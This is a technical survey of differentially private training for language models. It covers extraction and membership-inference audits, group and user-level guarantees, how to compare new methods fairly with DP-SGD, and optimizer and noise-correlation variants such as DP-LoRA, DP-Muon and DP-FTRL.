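DP-SGD's guarantee for a single record weakens quickly for a group of records, and an email address or phone number often appears in many. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested the risk to such repeated secrets by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text that came before each secret and could prompt the model, but couldn't see its weights.

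They fine-tuned four models with LoRA in three ways: normally, with clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The table gives the lowest tested number of repetitions at which the attacker recovered at least half of the secrets:

| Model | No privacy | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
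| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The attacker recovered no secrets from any model trained with DP-SGD, even after 50 repetitions and with random sampling of answers. Clipping alone delayed extraction in two models but did not prevent it, so the noise was necessary.

The formal guarantee can't explain this result. If each training example counts as one record, ε = 5 becomes ε = 250 for a secret with 50 copies, which rules out almost nothing. A more likely explanation is that DP-SGD learns rare facts badly. A secret with 50 copies appeared in about 0.06% of the examples, and the facts about invented creatures that DP-SGD failed to teach in ContinuousBench appeared in about 0.1%. The weakness that makes a private model less useful also seems to have protected these secrets, so a run with much larger batches might protect them less.

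The test included only 80 secrets that appeared 50 times, so extracting none of them in a single run is compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 4%. The membership scores did not reliably identify which secrets the attacker could extract from the other models, so an auditor needs to test for extraction directly.

VaultGemma's DP pretraining protects only the pretraining data, so its resistance to attack after non-private fine-tuning is not evidence of a guarantee for the fine-tuning data. The model may have resisted because it learned less from the new examples under these settings.

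### A benchmark that reports more leakage than ε allows

Marek and colleagues tested how leakage depends on the fine-tuning method and on how similar the private data is to the pretraining text. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B and several other open models in four ways:

- full fine-tuning
- LoRA
- training only the last layer
- prefix tuning, which trains a small set of extra numbers placed before the model's input

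Some of the private data came from the same collections of books, code and emails as Pythia's pretraining text. The rest, German Wikipedia articles and chat dialogues with summaries, differed more from that text.

Their main attack, RMIA, compares the model's loss on a passage with the loss of a reference model, and then compares the result with those for other passages. In its strongest version, the reference is a "shadow model" trained in the same way on a different part of the private dataset. The other three attacks use the original Pythia model as the reference or no reference at all. The table gives the AUC for full fine-tuning of Pythia 1B on the data closest to its pretraining text:

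| Private data | Shadow model, ε = 8 | Shadow model, ε = 0.1 | Other attacks, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books not used in pretraining | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Books used in pretraining | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Code | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Emails | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.50–0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection requires a very small ε, below about 0.1. But a valid guarantee at ε = 0.1 doesn't permit enough leakage to explain the shadow-model results. If the included and excluded passages come from the same distribution, no attack can have an AUC above about 0.525 at that ε. Doubling ε to allow for the replacement rule raises this limit only to 0.55. The paper doesn't state δ, but no reasonable value would explain the results, since an AUC of 0.75 would require a δ of about 0.27.

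Two other results in the paper make ordinary memorization an unlikely explanation. On three of the four datasets in the table, the AUC was slightly higher at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8, although the smaller ε requires much more noise. At ε = 0.1, the fully fine-tuned model also predicted held-out text slightly worse than the original Pythia on all six datasets.

#### Possible causes

The paper does not establish the cause. One possibility is that the passages excluded from the target model's training were part of the shadow model's training data. The shadow model would then predict those passages unusually well, and the attack could distinguish them from the target model's training passages by detecting what the shadow model had memorized. This would fit the near-random results of the other attacks. However, if both models had a valid guarantee of ε = 0.1, even this design would allow an AUC of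 only about 0.60, so the explanation works only if the shadow model had weaker privacy than the paper implies.

Leakage across related passages is another possibility. The researchers joined the texts and cut them into chunks of 256 tokens, and ε applies to one chunk. If whole books were either in or out of the training data, the model could learn about a book from many chunks. Twelve related chunks would be enough to raise the limit to 0.77. This would be real leakage, but the guarantee for a single chunk doesn't cover it.

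How the software formed batches could also have weakened the guarantee. The paper doesn't name the sampling method or the DP software, and the batches were small, with 4 to 64 examples. When Annamalai and colleagues audited shuffled training, they found that forming batches before shuffling made the actual ε at least 1.00 when the reported ε was 0.1. That would be almost enough to allow these AUCs, but the audits assumed a much stronger attacker.

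Finally, the program may have added too little noise. A separate canary test gives some support for this. It ranks a planted phrase against 256 similar phrases that were not in the data and scores it from 0 to about 8. A phrase the model hasn't memorized scores about 1.44 on average. For random-token phrases in data close to the pretraining text, full fine-tuning scored 3.74 at ε = 0.1 but only 1.56 at ε = 8. The paper's text, however, describes the results at ε = 0.1 as close to random guessing.

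This test uses no reference model, so a faulty one can't explain the high score. But the planted phrases all used the same ten tokens and appeared in 1% of the records. The model could have learned those tokens from many records together, which a per-record guarantee does not prevent.

Running the same attack on the original Pythia model, which never trained on the private split, would help to separate these causes. If the AUC were still well above 0.5 on the books, code or emails held out from pretraining, the fault would be in the test.

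#### Which findings remain useful

The attacks without a shadow model weakly support the claim that data close to the pretraining text is more vulnerable. At ε = 8, the attacks that used the original Pythia as a reference had an average AUC of 0.55 on such data and 0.51 on the other datasets.

The ranking of fine-tuning methods is less certain. LoRA often had the lowest AUC, and its average of 0.52 on data close to the pretraining text is within the limit for ε = 0.1. But on German Wikipedia its AUC reached 0.66 in the shadow-model attack, which is also higher than a valid guarantee would allow in a fair test.

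The benchmark also shows that private fine-tuning does little to hide what a model memorized during pretraining. After most kinds of fine-tuning, Pythia could still reproduce more than 460 passages from its pretraining data. Prefix tuning at ε = 0.1 reduced the number only to about 430.

### What audits have caught

Audits have exposed the false guarantees of shuffled training, and they have also caught faulty programs. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited an open-source program for private training with a stated ε of 0.21. They showed that the true value was at least 2.79.

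An audit has to be fairly tight to find such errors. Suppose a program claims ε = 4, but a mistake in the noise makes the true value 8. In the image-classifier test by Agrawal and colleagues, the three methods found lower bounds of 3.3, 4.7 and 6.7 for a model with ε = 8. The first bound would be consistent with the false claim, but either of the others would show that it was false.

Passing an audit does not prove that a program is correct, because a stronger attack might still find a violation. To verify that a developer added the noise, an outsider would need either a cryptographic proof that every training step followed the algorithm or a signed record from secure hardware that ran an approved program.

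## Why are new methods compared with DP-SGD, and what makes the comparison fair?

Researchers compare new private training methods with DP-SGD because it is general, well understood and easy to run, and because it performs far enough below non-private training to leave room for improvement. These comparisons can easily mislead, because the same ε can represent different levels of protection and because DP-SGD's performance depends so heavily on its settings that many new methods look good against a poorly tuned baseline.

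### Why DP-SGD is the default

*Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (2024) proposes a rival method but calls DP-SGD the "de-facto private training method of the last decade". One reason for this status is that DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers the trained weights, so by the post-processing rule, a developer can publish the model, answer any number of questions with it or generate synthetic text without further privacy loss.

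Private prediction protects a model's outputs rather than its weights, and every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, tested one such method, PMixED, which spreads a fixed budget over all the tokens it will release. It kept at most 56% of the improvement available without privacy, and only 1% to 3% when the budget had to cover a million tokens. They also point out that DP-SGD's guarantee holds against an attacker who has the weights, so a company that only lets customers send prompts gives up some model quality to guard against a stronger attacker than it faces.

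DP-SGD works with any differentiable loss that is a sum of terms, one for each record. Clipping limits a record's influence whatever the loss is, so the same procedure can train a classifier or a dialogue model. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, call DP-SGD a "drop-in replacement" for ordinary SGD.

DP-SGD also has mature privacy accounting and software. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that specialized libraries now typically handle the accounting. For example, Ramesh and colleagues combined Opacus with an existing privacy loss distribution (PLD) accountant and needed no new proof. A new method often requires its own privacy analysis, which may contain mistakes or overstate the privacy loss.

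### What has to match

Two results are comparable only if several conditions are the same:

| Condition | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Base model | A stronger pretrained model raises the score of either method. |
| ε and δ | A smaller ε with a larger δ can mean weaker protection. |
| Privacy unit | Protecting one email takes less noise than protecting everything its sender wrote. |
| Adjacency | Replacing a record can move the gradient sum twice as far as removing it. |
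| Sampling scheme | Shuffling with noise calculated for Poisson subsampling gives less privacy than the stated ε. |
| Computing power | A small budget rules out the large batches that DP-SGD needs. |
| Tuning effort | Extra trials raise the score of whichever method gets them. |

The choice of base model can affect accuracy more than a new method does. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, DP-Adam at ε = 8 reached 83.2% on MNLI with RoBERTa-base and 87.0% with RoBERTa-large.

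Training two methods for the same number of epochs does not always give them the same computing power. RGP, the rival method in that paper, was faster per update than full fine-tuning but needed more than three times as many epochs, so the two took about the same time. Giving both the same number of epochs would have put RGP at a disadvantage. DP-SGD had a similar problem in the scaling-law experiments with BERT, where no single configuration was best at every ε.

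### Why replacing a record is a stricter test

The add-or-remove rule suits an attacker who wants to know whether someone's record is in the data. Sometimes the attacker already knows it is. Suppose a hospital announces that it trained a model on all of last year's patient records. A neighbor who knows that Jane Doe was a patient may want to learn her diagnosis. The neighbor then has to tell apart two datasets that both contain her record, but with different diagnoses.

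*Beyond Membership* warns that an ε calculated under the add-or-remove rule overstates the protection against such attacks. In its experiments, the attacker learned more than that ε implies. Many software libraries use this rule, so a developer who wants to hide people's attributes could rely on the wrong number.

Replacing a record can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, compared with C for adding or removing one, so the same ε requires twice as much noise under replacement if every record enters every batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes guarantees under replacement as typically twice as strong as those under addition or removal.

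In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua and colleagues give a general conversion. A guarantee of (ε, δ) under the zero-out rule implies one of

(2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)

under replacement. For *VaultGemma*, which uses the zero-out rule, ε = 2 becomes 4 and δ rises from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The largest factor by which one record can change a probability rises from 7.4 to about 55. If one paper reports ε = 8 under replacement and another reports ε = 8 under add-or-remove, the method tested under replacement met a stricter standard, which may be the only reason for a lower score.

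### What private tuning costs

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* reports that, depending on the settings, DP training can produce a model that performs barely better than an untrained one or nearly as well as the best available. A developer therefore has to try several settings, but using private data to choose among them leaks information about that data.

Suppose a developer trains 25 models, each with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and keeps the best. Adding the ε values gives a total of 25. If each run behaves like a single Gaussian release, μ grows with the square root of the number of runs, from 0.27 to 1.35, and the total ε is about 6. Even this overstates the privacy loss, because it covers the release of all 25 models and the developer releases only one.

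*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) cites better analyses by Liu and Talwar (2018) and by Papernot and Steinke (2022), under which the total privacy loss of training and selection can be as low as two to three times that of training one model. These analyses require the number of trials to be random. If everyone knew that there were 25 trials, releasing a mediocre model would reveal that all 25 had gone badly, which leaks information from every run. If the number is random, a mediocre model could also mean that there were few trials.

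Even then, the developer might have to run each trial at ε = 1 to end up with a total of ε = 3. When σ is well above 1, that takes about 2.7 times as much noise as a single run at ε = 3.

Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to tune:

- **Using less data.** Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random subset of the private data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset. This reduced both the privacy loss and the computing time, and gave better results than Papernot and Steinke's method.
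- **Using a smaller model.** The transfer method of Wang and colleagues finds a learning rate on a small model. This saves computing time, but if the small model trains on private data, its privacy loss still counts towards the total.
- **Removing a setting.** Wang and colleagues also use automatic clipping, which scales every gradient to the same length, so the developer doesn't have to tune the clipping norm.
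- **Changing the form of the guarantee.** *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) gives a general tuning algorithm that also covers guarantees whose ε depends on the result released.

Tuning also takes a lot of computing time. Ramesh and colleagues needed about 24 hours on an A100 GPU for each privately fine-tuned model. At that rate, testing every combination of five learning rates and four clipping norms would take 480 GPU-hours. Less familiar settings can matter too. Ramesh and colleagues increased LoRA's scaling factor, which multiplies its correction to the weights, from 32 to 512 instead of raising the learning rate. A baseline that keeps the usual value may learn less from the same data.

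Many papers don't count tuning in their reported ε. The ranking can still be fair if both methods had the same number of trials, although both values of ε are then too low. *DP-LAC* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt the clipping norm during federated fine-tuning, does account for tuning. It gives each tuned baseline only ε/3, so that the total after tuning is about ε, and gives its own method the full ε because that method has no privacy-related settings to tune. This is a reasonable way to credit a method for being easy to use, but it is fair only if the new method's other settings, such as its learning rate, didn't receive extra tuning that isn't counted in its ε.

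The paper also compares the methods at their default settings, with the full ε and one run each. All of them start with a clipping norm of 8. This can favor methods that adapt their clipping norm over those that keep it fixed, because adaptive methods can recover from a bad starting value.

### How a weak baseline flatters a new method

Early work on private language models underestimated DP-SGD. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) first reported that full fine-tuning with DP-SGD could not compete with methods that train fewer weights. A later update to the paper acknowledged that other researchers had made full fine-tuning perform as well as those methods. The paper that introduced RGP had also reported poor results for full fine-tuning, partly because of the software bug described earlier.

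How the task is set up can have just as large an effect. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-base at ε = 8, RGP scored 91.6%. DP-Adam scored 85.9% with a new output layer and 92.1% with the reworded task, so RGP was 5.7 points better than the first setup and 0.5 points worse than the second.

The comparison with the reworded task is unfair to RGP because the paper reports no RGP scores with that wording. When neither method used it, RGP scored higher than DP-SGD on two of the four tasks with RoBERTa-large. These results support the claim that DP-SGD is a strong baseline, but they don't show that it is a better algorithm than RGP.

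Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 methods for private image classification, each of which had been reported as the best at the time. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers, but when they changed the dataset or the network, only seven methods fully delivered the reported improvement. The papers on the other four had weaknesses such as testing on few tasks, reporting a single run or not checking which part of the method caused the improvement. Switching from JAX to PyTorch typically changed accuracy by one or two percentage points, which can be as large as the improvement reported for a new method.

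Noise also makes private results vary more from run to run, so one lucky run can pass for progress. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend training both methods under the same conditions several times and testing the paired differences. A common rule for the number of pairs is

n ≈ 16/d²,

where d is the improvement divided by the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the improvement is as large as the standard deviation, the test needs 16 pairs, or 32 trained models. At 24 GPU-hours per model, that is 768 GPU-hours for one comparison at one value of ε. An improvement twice as large would need only four pairs.

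The experiments cover only images, so we don't know what share of methods would hold up for language models. Language model research has similar incentives and randomness, and training a language model many times is usually more expensive.

### When a guarantee for one record is not enough

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 for one sequence weakens to ε = 14 for a passage that appears seven times in the training data, and δ grows even faster than ε.

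Both values come from removing the copies one at a time. Let D₁ be the dataset without the first copy and D₂ the dataset without the first two. The definition of DP gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ.

Applying it again to the probability on the right gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After k copies, the group-privacy bound is

ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

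When seven sequences each contain a copy of the same text, VaultGemma's δ for that text grows from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A simpler and looser version of the formula, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, gives about 10⁻⁴. Both values are far above the recommended limit of one divided by the number of records, about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for VaultGemma.

Seven copies of a document may also appear in more than seven sequences, because the software that packed documents into sequences could split a document between two of them. If it split every copy, k would be 14 and δ_k would exceed 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. In most of the source datasets, documents were sampled fewer than three times.

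A direct calculation for DP-SGD would be tighter than the general bound, which uses only ε and δ and so must hold for even the worst procedure with those values. In VaultGemma's training, each sequence had only about a 0.004% chance of entering a given batch, so two copies rarely influenced the same step. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that relying on the general bound had led earlier work to add orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. With a direct analysis, ε grows almost in proportion to the number of examples per user, instead of exponentially.

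### Two ways to protect everything a user wrote

Duplicates are one reason to protect more than a single record. Another is that some people contribute far more text than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Enron emails, where the median sender wrote two training emails and the most active wrote 5,049. A guarantee for each email protects the most active sender much less than the median sender.

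Developers can adapt DP-SGD to protect whole users in two ways:

- **Example sampling** keeps at most k records from each user and then runs ordinary DP-SGD on individual records. The developer adds enough extra noise to cover a user whose k records all change at once.
- **User sampling** draws a random batch of users. For each one, the program averages the gradients of several of their records and clips that average to length C. Adding or removing a user then changes the sum by at most C, and the privacy accountant treats users as records.

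Example sampling needs few changes to existing software, while user sampling may require a new way of loading data. Chua and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning GPT-2 with LoRA on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries in which they treated each book as a user. The table gives the perplexity, where lower is better:

| Dataset | ε | Example sampling | User sampling |
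|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| Enron | 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| Enron | 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| BookSum | 1 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| BookSum | 3 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| BookSum | 8 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User sampling was slightly better in five of the six cases, but the differences were tiny compared with the loss in performance from adding privacy. Without clipping or noise, the same procedures reached a perplexity of about 19 on Enron.

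The number of records per user, k, mattered more. With example sampling at ε = 8, raising k from 2 to 10 lowered the Enron perplexity from 30.1 to 28.5. At ε = 1, the best of the three tested values was 5, because a larger k also requires more noise. User sampling was less sensitive to the clipping norm, probably because a user's average gradient varies less than the gradient of a single record.

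Both datasets had few users, with roughly 18,000 senders in Enron and fewer than 200 books in BookSum. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that user-level DP can greatly reduce performance when there are few users, and that studies commonly use around 100,000 users.

Chua and colleagues also examined an algorithm by Asi and Liu that has the best proven error rate for user-level DP under certain assumptions. It adds less noise than ordinary user sampling only if most users' gradients lie very close together, generally within a tenth of the clipping norm. In these datasets, the distance was about as large as the clipping norm, so the algorithm had no noise advantage.

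Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, worked with more users and fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on posts from the programming site StackOverflow and on news articles. They had both methods process the same number of examples per step. User sampling was generally better when each user had varied examples. It had a significant advantage when the privacy guarantee was strong or a lot of compute was available.

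The later summary by Ganesh and Charles matches the earlier results on computing power but not on privacy. It reports that example sampling did better on the news articles when the researchers wanted more privacy or used little computing power. The better method under strong privacy may therefore depend on the dataset. Both methods improved on the pretrained model.

They also found ways to choose the limit on examples per user without extra training runs. The median number of examples per user worked well as the limit for example sampling. For user sampling, they chose the limit that minimized the predicted noise. A new method proposed as an improvement on user-level DP-SGD should be compared with a baseline that uses such a limit, because keeping all the data requires enough noise to cover the most active user.

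### Does public pretraining undermine private fine-tuning?

Most private language models start from a model that someone else pretrained without privacy. In favor of this approach, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that private fine-tuning of models such as BERT and GPT-2 caused only modest losses of performance. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* that the approach may be less private and less useful than it seems.

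They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The privacy guarantee still holds because it covers only the users' messages, and the number came from GPT-2's pretraining data. The company is invented, but GPT-2 did memorize this man's number, which he had once published alongside technical documents.

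Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on the number can cause harm even though it was already published, because a model can spread information far beyond the context in which someone shared it. They compare this to doxing, where collecting and spreading scattered personal details causes harm even if each was already public. Some text also reaches the web without its author's knowledge, such as a private chat transcript in GPT-2's training data. Tramèr and colleagues worry that calling such models private could make people distrust DP in general, including where an organization applies it to all its data.

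Better explanations of what DP covers would help, but Tramèr and colleagues doubt they would be enough, since people already find the guarantee hard to understand. Developers could instead pretrain on carefully selected text or on text whose owners have consented. They could also pretrain with DP, as Google did for VaultGemma, though the model would perform much worse.

#### Overlap between public and private data

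Tramèr and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks exaggerate how much public pretraining helps, because the "private" data resembles the public data. Researchers often pretrain a model on ImageNet and then train it privately on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet already contains all ten CIFAR-10 categories. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on that dataset, so it achieves perfect privacy (ε = 0) for CIFAR-10. Private language models have the same problem when their pretraining and fine-tuning text both come from the web.

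Sensitive data such as medical records may be much less like the web. The best evidence against this concern is a 2023 study by Leonard Berrada and colleagues, who privately fine-tuned pretrained models on chest X-rays and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can carry over to specialized fields, but add that the study didn't train a model privately from scratch, so it doesn't show how much pretraining helped. For language models, ContinuousBench avoids overlap with the pretraining data by testing facts that could not have been in it.

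If a new method and DP-SGD start from the same pretrained model, the pretraining data is equally unprotected in both. Overlap between the pretraining data and the private data can still distort the comparison, because the pretrained model may almost solve the task already, and then a method that barely changes the weights can match one that learns much more from the private data. A method that uses additional public data also has an advantage unless the DP-SGD baseline can train on that data too.

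#### Large models and cloud services

Public pretraining works best with large models, which many people can't run on their own devices. Tramèr and colleagues point out that users may then have to send private text to a cloud service, so better protection for the training data can mean less privacy for the people using the model. They acknowledge that smaller models have since improved. DP-SGD doesn't protect the prompts users send to a service, so a smaller model that runs on the user's device can be the more private choice even if it has a larger ε.

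## Which methods improve on DP-SGD while keeping noisy gradients?

Researchers have tried to improve DP-SGD by training fewer weights, changing the optimizer and correlating the noise between steps. Few of the reported gains on language models clearly exceed the variation between runs. Correlated noise has the strongest practical record, because Google uses it to train models for its Android keyboard.

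### Training fewer weights with DP-LoRA

The norm of the noise vector grows with the number of trained weights, so training fewer weights reduces it. In 2021, *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* did this by applying DP-SGD to LoRA, a combination researchers now call DP-LoRA. LoRA's correction to a weight matrix is the product BA of two thin matrices. DP-LoRA computes each example's gradient for B and A only, clips it and adds noise. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer with an inner width of 16, this reduces the noise norm by a factor of about 11 at the same σ and C.

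The noise also passes through the product of the two matrices. If noise shifts them by E_B and E_A, the correction becomes

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + B·E_A + E_B·A + E_B·E_A.

The last term multiplies one noise matrix by the other. Training usually starts with B = 0, which makes the true gradient of A zero, so the first update to A consists entirely of noise.

Dong treats DP-LoRA as an improvement on private full fine-tuning, but it performed worse in the GPT-2 experiments on restaurant descriptions. Training fewer weights shortens the noise vector, which helps only if the gain outweighs what the model loses by having fewer weights to train.

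### Choosing which layers to train

DP-SelFT, the method that Dong proposes, trains only some of the model's layers and chooses them by testing how well they tolerate noise. For a classification task, it works as follows:

1. Ask a commercial language model for many examples of a general kind, such as film reviews. The prompts contain no private data.
2. Let each private record vote for the most similar generated example, add noise to the vote counts and keep the examples with the most votes. Noisy counts of the private records' labels then determine each example's label.
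3. For each candidate set of layers, briefly train those layers on some of the labeled examples and measure accuracy on the rest.
4. Train the best set of layers on the private data with DP-AdamW, a variant of DP-Adam.

Only the voting and the final training use the privacy budget. The developer can test any number of layer sets on the generated examples without further privacy loss because of the post-processing rule.

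In the third step, DP-SelFT disturbs each update with the most harmful noise of the same length as the noise expected in private training. This test is severe because random noise spread over a million weights has only about a thousandth of its length along any one direction, so it rarely does comparable damage. The test could therefore reject layers that DP-SGD would train successfully. Dong argues that layers that pass are more likely to withstand whatever noise occurs, and reports experiments that support each part of the design.

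### Adding noise only in a subspace

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DP-SFT, which restricts the directions in which the weights can move. It starts with one epoch of ordinary private training and saves the weights at regular intervals. It then subtracts the starting weights from each saved copy and uses singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of the movement. These directions form the columns of a matrix P.

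In the second stage, the program projects each example's gradient g onto the k directions, clips the result and adds noise:

h = Σ clip(Pᵀg, C) + N(0, σ²C²I).

It then maps the total back to the full set of weights as Ph. The noise has k independent components instead of one per weight.

DP-SFT adds as much noise as ordinary DP-SGD along the directions it keeps, at the same σ and C, and none in any other direction. Projected gradients are also shorter, so clipping removes less from them. But both stages use private data, so they have to share the privacy budget. When σ is well above 1, splitting ε = 8 equally between them means the second stage needs nearly twice as much noise as a single run of the same length with the full budget. Storing P can also take a lot of memory, about 50 GB for 100 directions in GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

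Zheng and colleagues report consistent gains over other private methods. They also find that directions learned on one task can work on another, so a developer could learn them from public data and use the whole privacy budget for the second stage.

A fixed subspace may stop suiting the model as training proceeds. *PE-SGD* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the subspace during training with an evolutionary method, and also adds the noise at a different point. Its reported advantage over DP-SGD is clearest when the private dataset and ε are both small. In that situation, DP-SGD can't reduce the noise by using larger batches of private records.

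One change to the model itself improved results while *increasing* the number of weights. GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. In *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026), El Mais, Chehab and colleagues gave each task its own matrix, which adds about 39 million weights to GPT-2. Under DP-SGD, accuracy rose by up to 4.74 percentage points on three classification tasks. The separate matrices also work with standard ghost clipping, which otherwise miscalculates the gradient's length. A shared matrix receives one gradient from each use, and the squared length of their sum is

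‖g₁ + g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2(g₁·g₂).

Ghost clipping leaves out the last term. If that term is positive, the calculated length is too small, and the clipped gradient can be longer than C. The stated ε would then be too low.

### Why noise disrupts Adam

Adam divides each weight's update by √v. In DP-Adam, the noise adds its own variance to v, the running average of the squared gradient:

E[g̃²] = g² + (σC/B)².

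Suppose C = 1, σ = 1 and B = 1,000, and the average clipped gradient has a length of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 million weights. Each weight's gradient is then 0.00001, and its square is 10⁻¹⁰. The noise adds 10⁻⁶ to v, which is 10,000 times as much. √v is therefore about 0.001 for every weight, so DP-Adam behaves much like DP-SGD with momentum.

A variant called DP-AdamBC subtracts the known noise variance from v before taking the square root. But v is only an estimate, and with Adam's usual β₂ = 0.999, its random variation in the example would leave an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ after the subtraction. That is about 300 times the value the correction is meant to recover, so it can help only with weights whose gradients are fairly large compared with the noise.

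*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) uses only the largest entries of the noisy gradient at each step, about 1% of the total, and saves the rest in a buffer that it adds to the next gradient. A small but steady signal builds up in the buffer faster than the noise does, so it can eventually become large enough to use. The optimizer saves memory by storing the buffer at four bits per number. All of this happens after the noise is added, so ε does not change.

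### Muon with noisy gradients

Muon treats the momentum of each weight matrix as a whole. If the momentum has the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where the singular values in Σ give the strength of each direction, Muon updates the weights with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

Three groups independently developed a private version of Muon in 2026, and all three call it DP-Muon. Shanmugam and colleagues report large gains over DP-SGD on image tasks with large batches. Gaponov and colleagues proved that clipping mainly shortens the average gradient and that its effect on direction depends on how much the examples' gradients differ. Muon ignores the gradient's length, so clipping affects its updates only by changing the gradient's direction. Noise is a greater problem, because Muon gives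 a direction that is almost all noise the same strength in the update as one with a clear signal.

Kim and Fan (2026), in *DP-Muon*, correct a bias that arises because Muon's calculation is nonlinear. Squaring a number shows how the correction works. If zero-mean noise with variance ν² is added to x, the square of the result exceeds x² by ν² on average. Adding independent noise with the same variance again raises the average excess to 2ν². Doubling the first square and subtracting the second therefore gives x² on average.

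Their optimizer, DP-MuonBC, applies the same idea to Muon's function Q:

2Q(M) − ½[Q(M + νU) + Q(M − νU)].

Here U is fresh random noise and ν = σC/B. For small ν, the correction reduces the bias from order ν² to order ν⁴. U is independent of the data, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The correction does not undo clipping or remove the random variation in the update.

### Noise that partly cancels

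DP-SGD draws independent noise at every step. With a constant learning rate, the final weights depend on the sum of all the noisy gradients, so after T steps the noise in each coordinate of the sum has standard deviation σC√T. DP-FTRL, which Peter Kairouz and colleagues introduced in 2021, correlates the noise across steps so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

In a simple version, the program draws independent noise zₜ at each step but adds

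zₜ − ½zₜ₋₁.

Every noise draw except the last then contributes only half its size to the final sum. An attacker who sees all the noisy gradients can partly reverse this by adding to each one half of the previous gradient, a quarter of the one before that and so on, which leaves independent noise. A record used once appears in several of these combined results, with weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The squares of the weights add up to 4/3, so the noise must be √(4/3), or about 1.15, times as strong for the same privacy. The noise in the final sum is still 42% smaller than with independent draws.

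Better weights cancel much more. Let A be the matrix that turns the gradients G into running totals, with ones on and below the diagonal. *Matrix factorization* writes A as a product BC and releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is independent noise. (B and C are matrices here.) The columns of C determine how much noise a record requires, and B determines how much of the noise reaches the running totals. One good choice adds zₜ − ½zₜ₋₁ − ⅛zₜ₋₂ − (1/16)zₜ₋₃ and so on. If each record is used once in 1,000 steps, the noise in the final sum has a standard deviation of 3.3σ, compared with 31.6σ for independent noise with the same privacy.

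This comparison leaves out the privacy that DP-SGD gains from random batches. DP-FTRL is most useful when a developer can't sample at random, such as when training on phones that are only sometimes available. Reusing a record makes the calculation harder. In the simple version above, two uses in consecutive steps require about 22% more noise than two uses far apart, because their effects overlap.

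#### How Google trains keyboard models

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google applies this method to Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the older system, phones computed the updates themselves, and each could contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. Google worked out afterwards how many rounds had separated a phone's contributions.

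The new system collects encrypted training data from the phones and processes it in secure server hardware that hides it from the operator. Because all the data is available in advance, the program can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. Public logs show which programs may read the data, so outsiders can check how the training protects privacy. The program also has to prevent restarts from leaking information. If it repeated a round with fresh noise after releasing the result, someone could compare the two results and learn more about the data.

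Google reports faster training, better accuracy and a smaller ε for Gboard models. The older system also used DP-FTRL, so these gains come from better scheduling and noise correlation and do not measure an advantage over DP-SGD. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

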